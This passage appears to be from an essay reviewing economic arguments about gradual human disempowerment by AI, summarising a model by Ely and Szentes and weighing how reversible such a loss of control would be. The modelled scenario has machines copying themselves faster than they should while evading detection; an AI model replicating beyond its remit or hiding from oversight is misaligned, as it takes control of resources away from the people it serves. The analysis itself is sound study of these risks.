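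Hadfield and Koh also describe an extreme model by Ely and Szentes (2023), in which AI can make either goods for people or more copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and nobody can reliably tell them from the rest. They spread until the economy consists of AI making AI and people consume nothing. This result depends on the implausible assumption that buyers can't spot the faulty machines even as consumer goods run out. But the model does show that markets can fail to serve people even though people set them up.

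The claim that people could not reverse the process has the least evidence behind it. Kulveit and colleagues rely on argument and historical comparison rather than measurement. People have reversed some large losses of control before, for instance by breaking up monopolies, and they could reverse this one while AI-run firms still depended on courts, power stations and data centres that people controlled. Reversal gets harder as people lose the necessary skills. A wholesaler that regrets closing its credit department can hire staff from a rival, but if every wholesaler closed its own ten years ago, there will be hardly anyone to hire.
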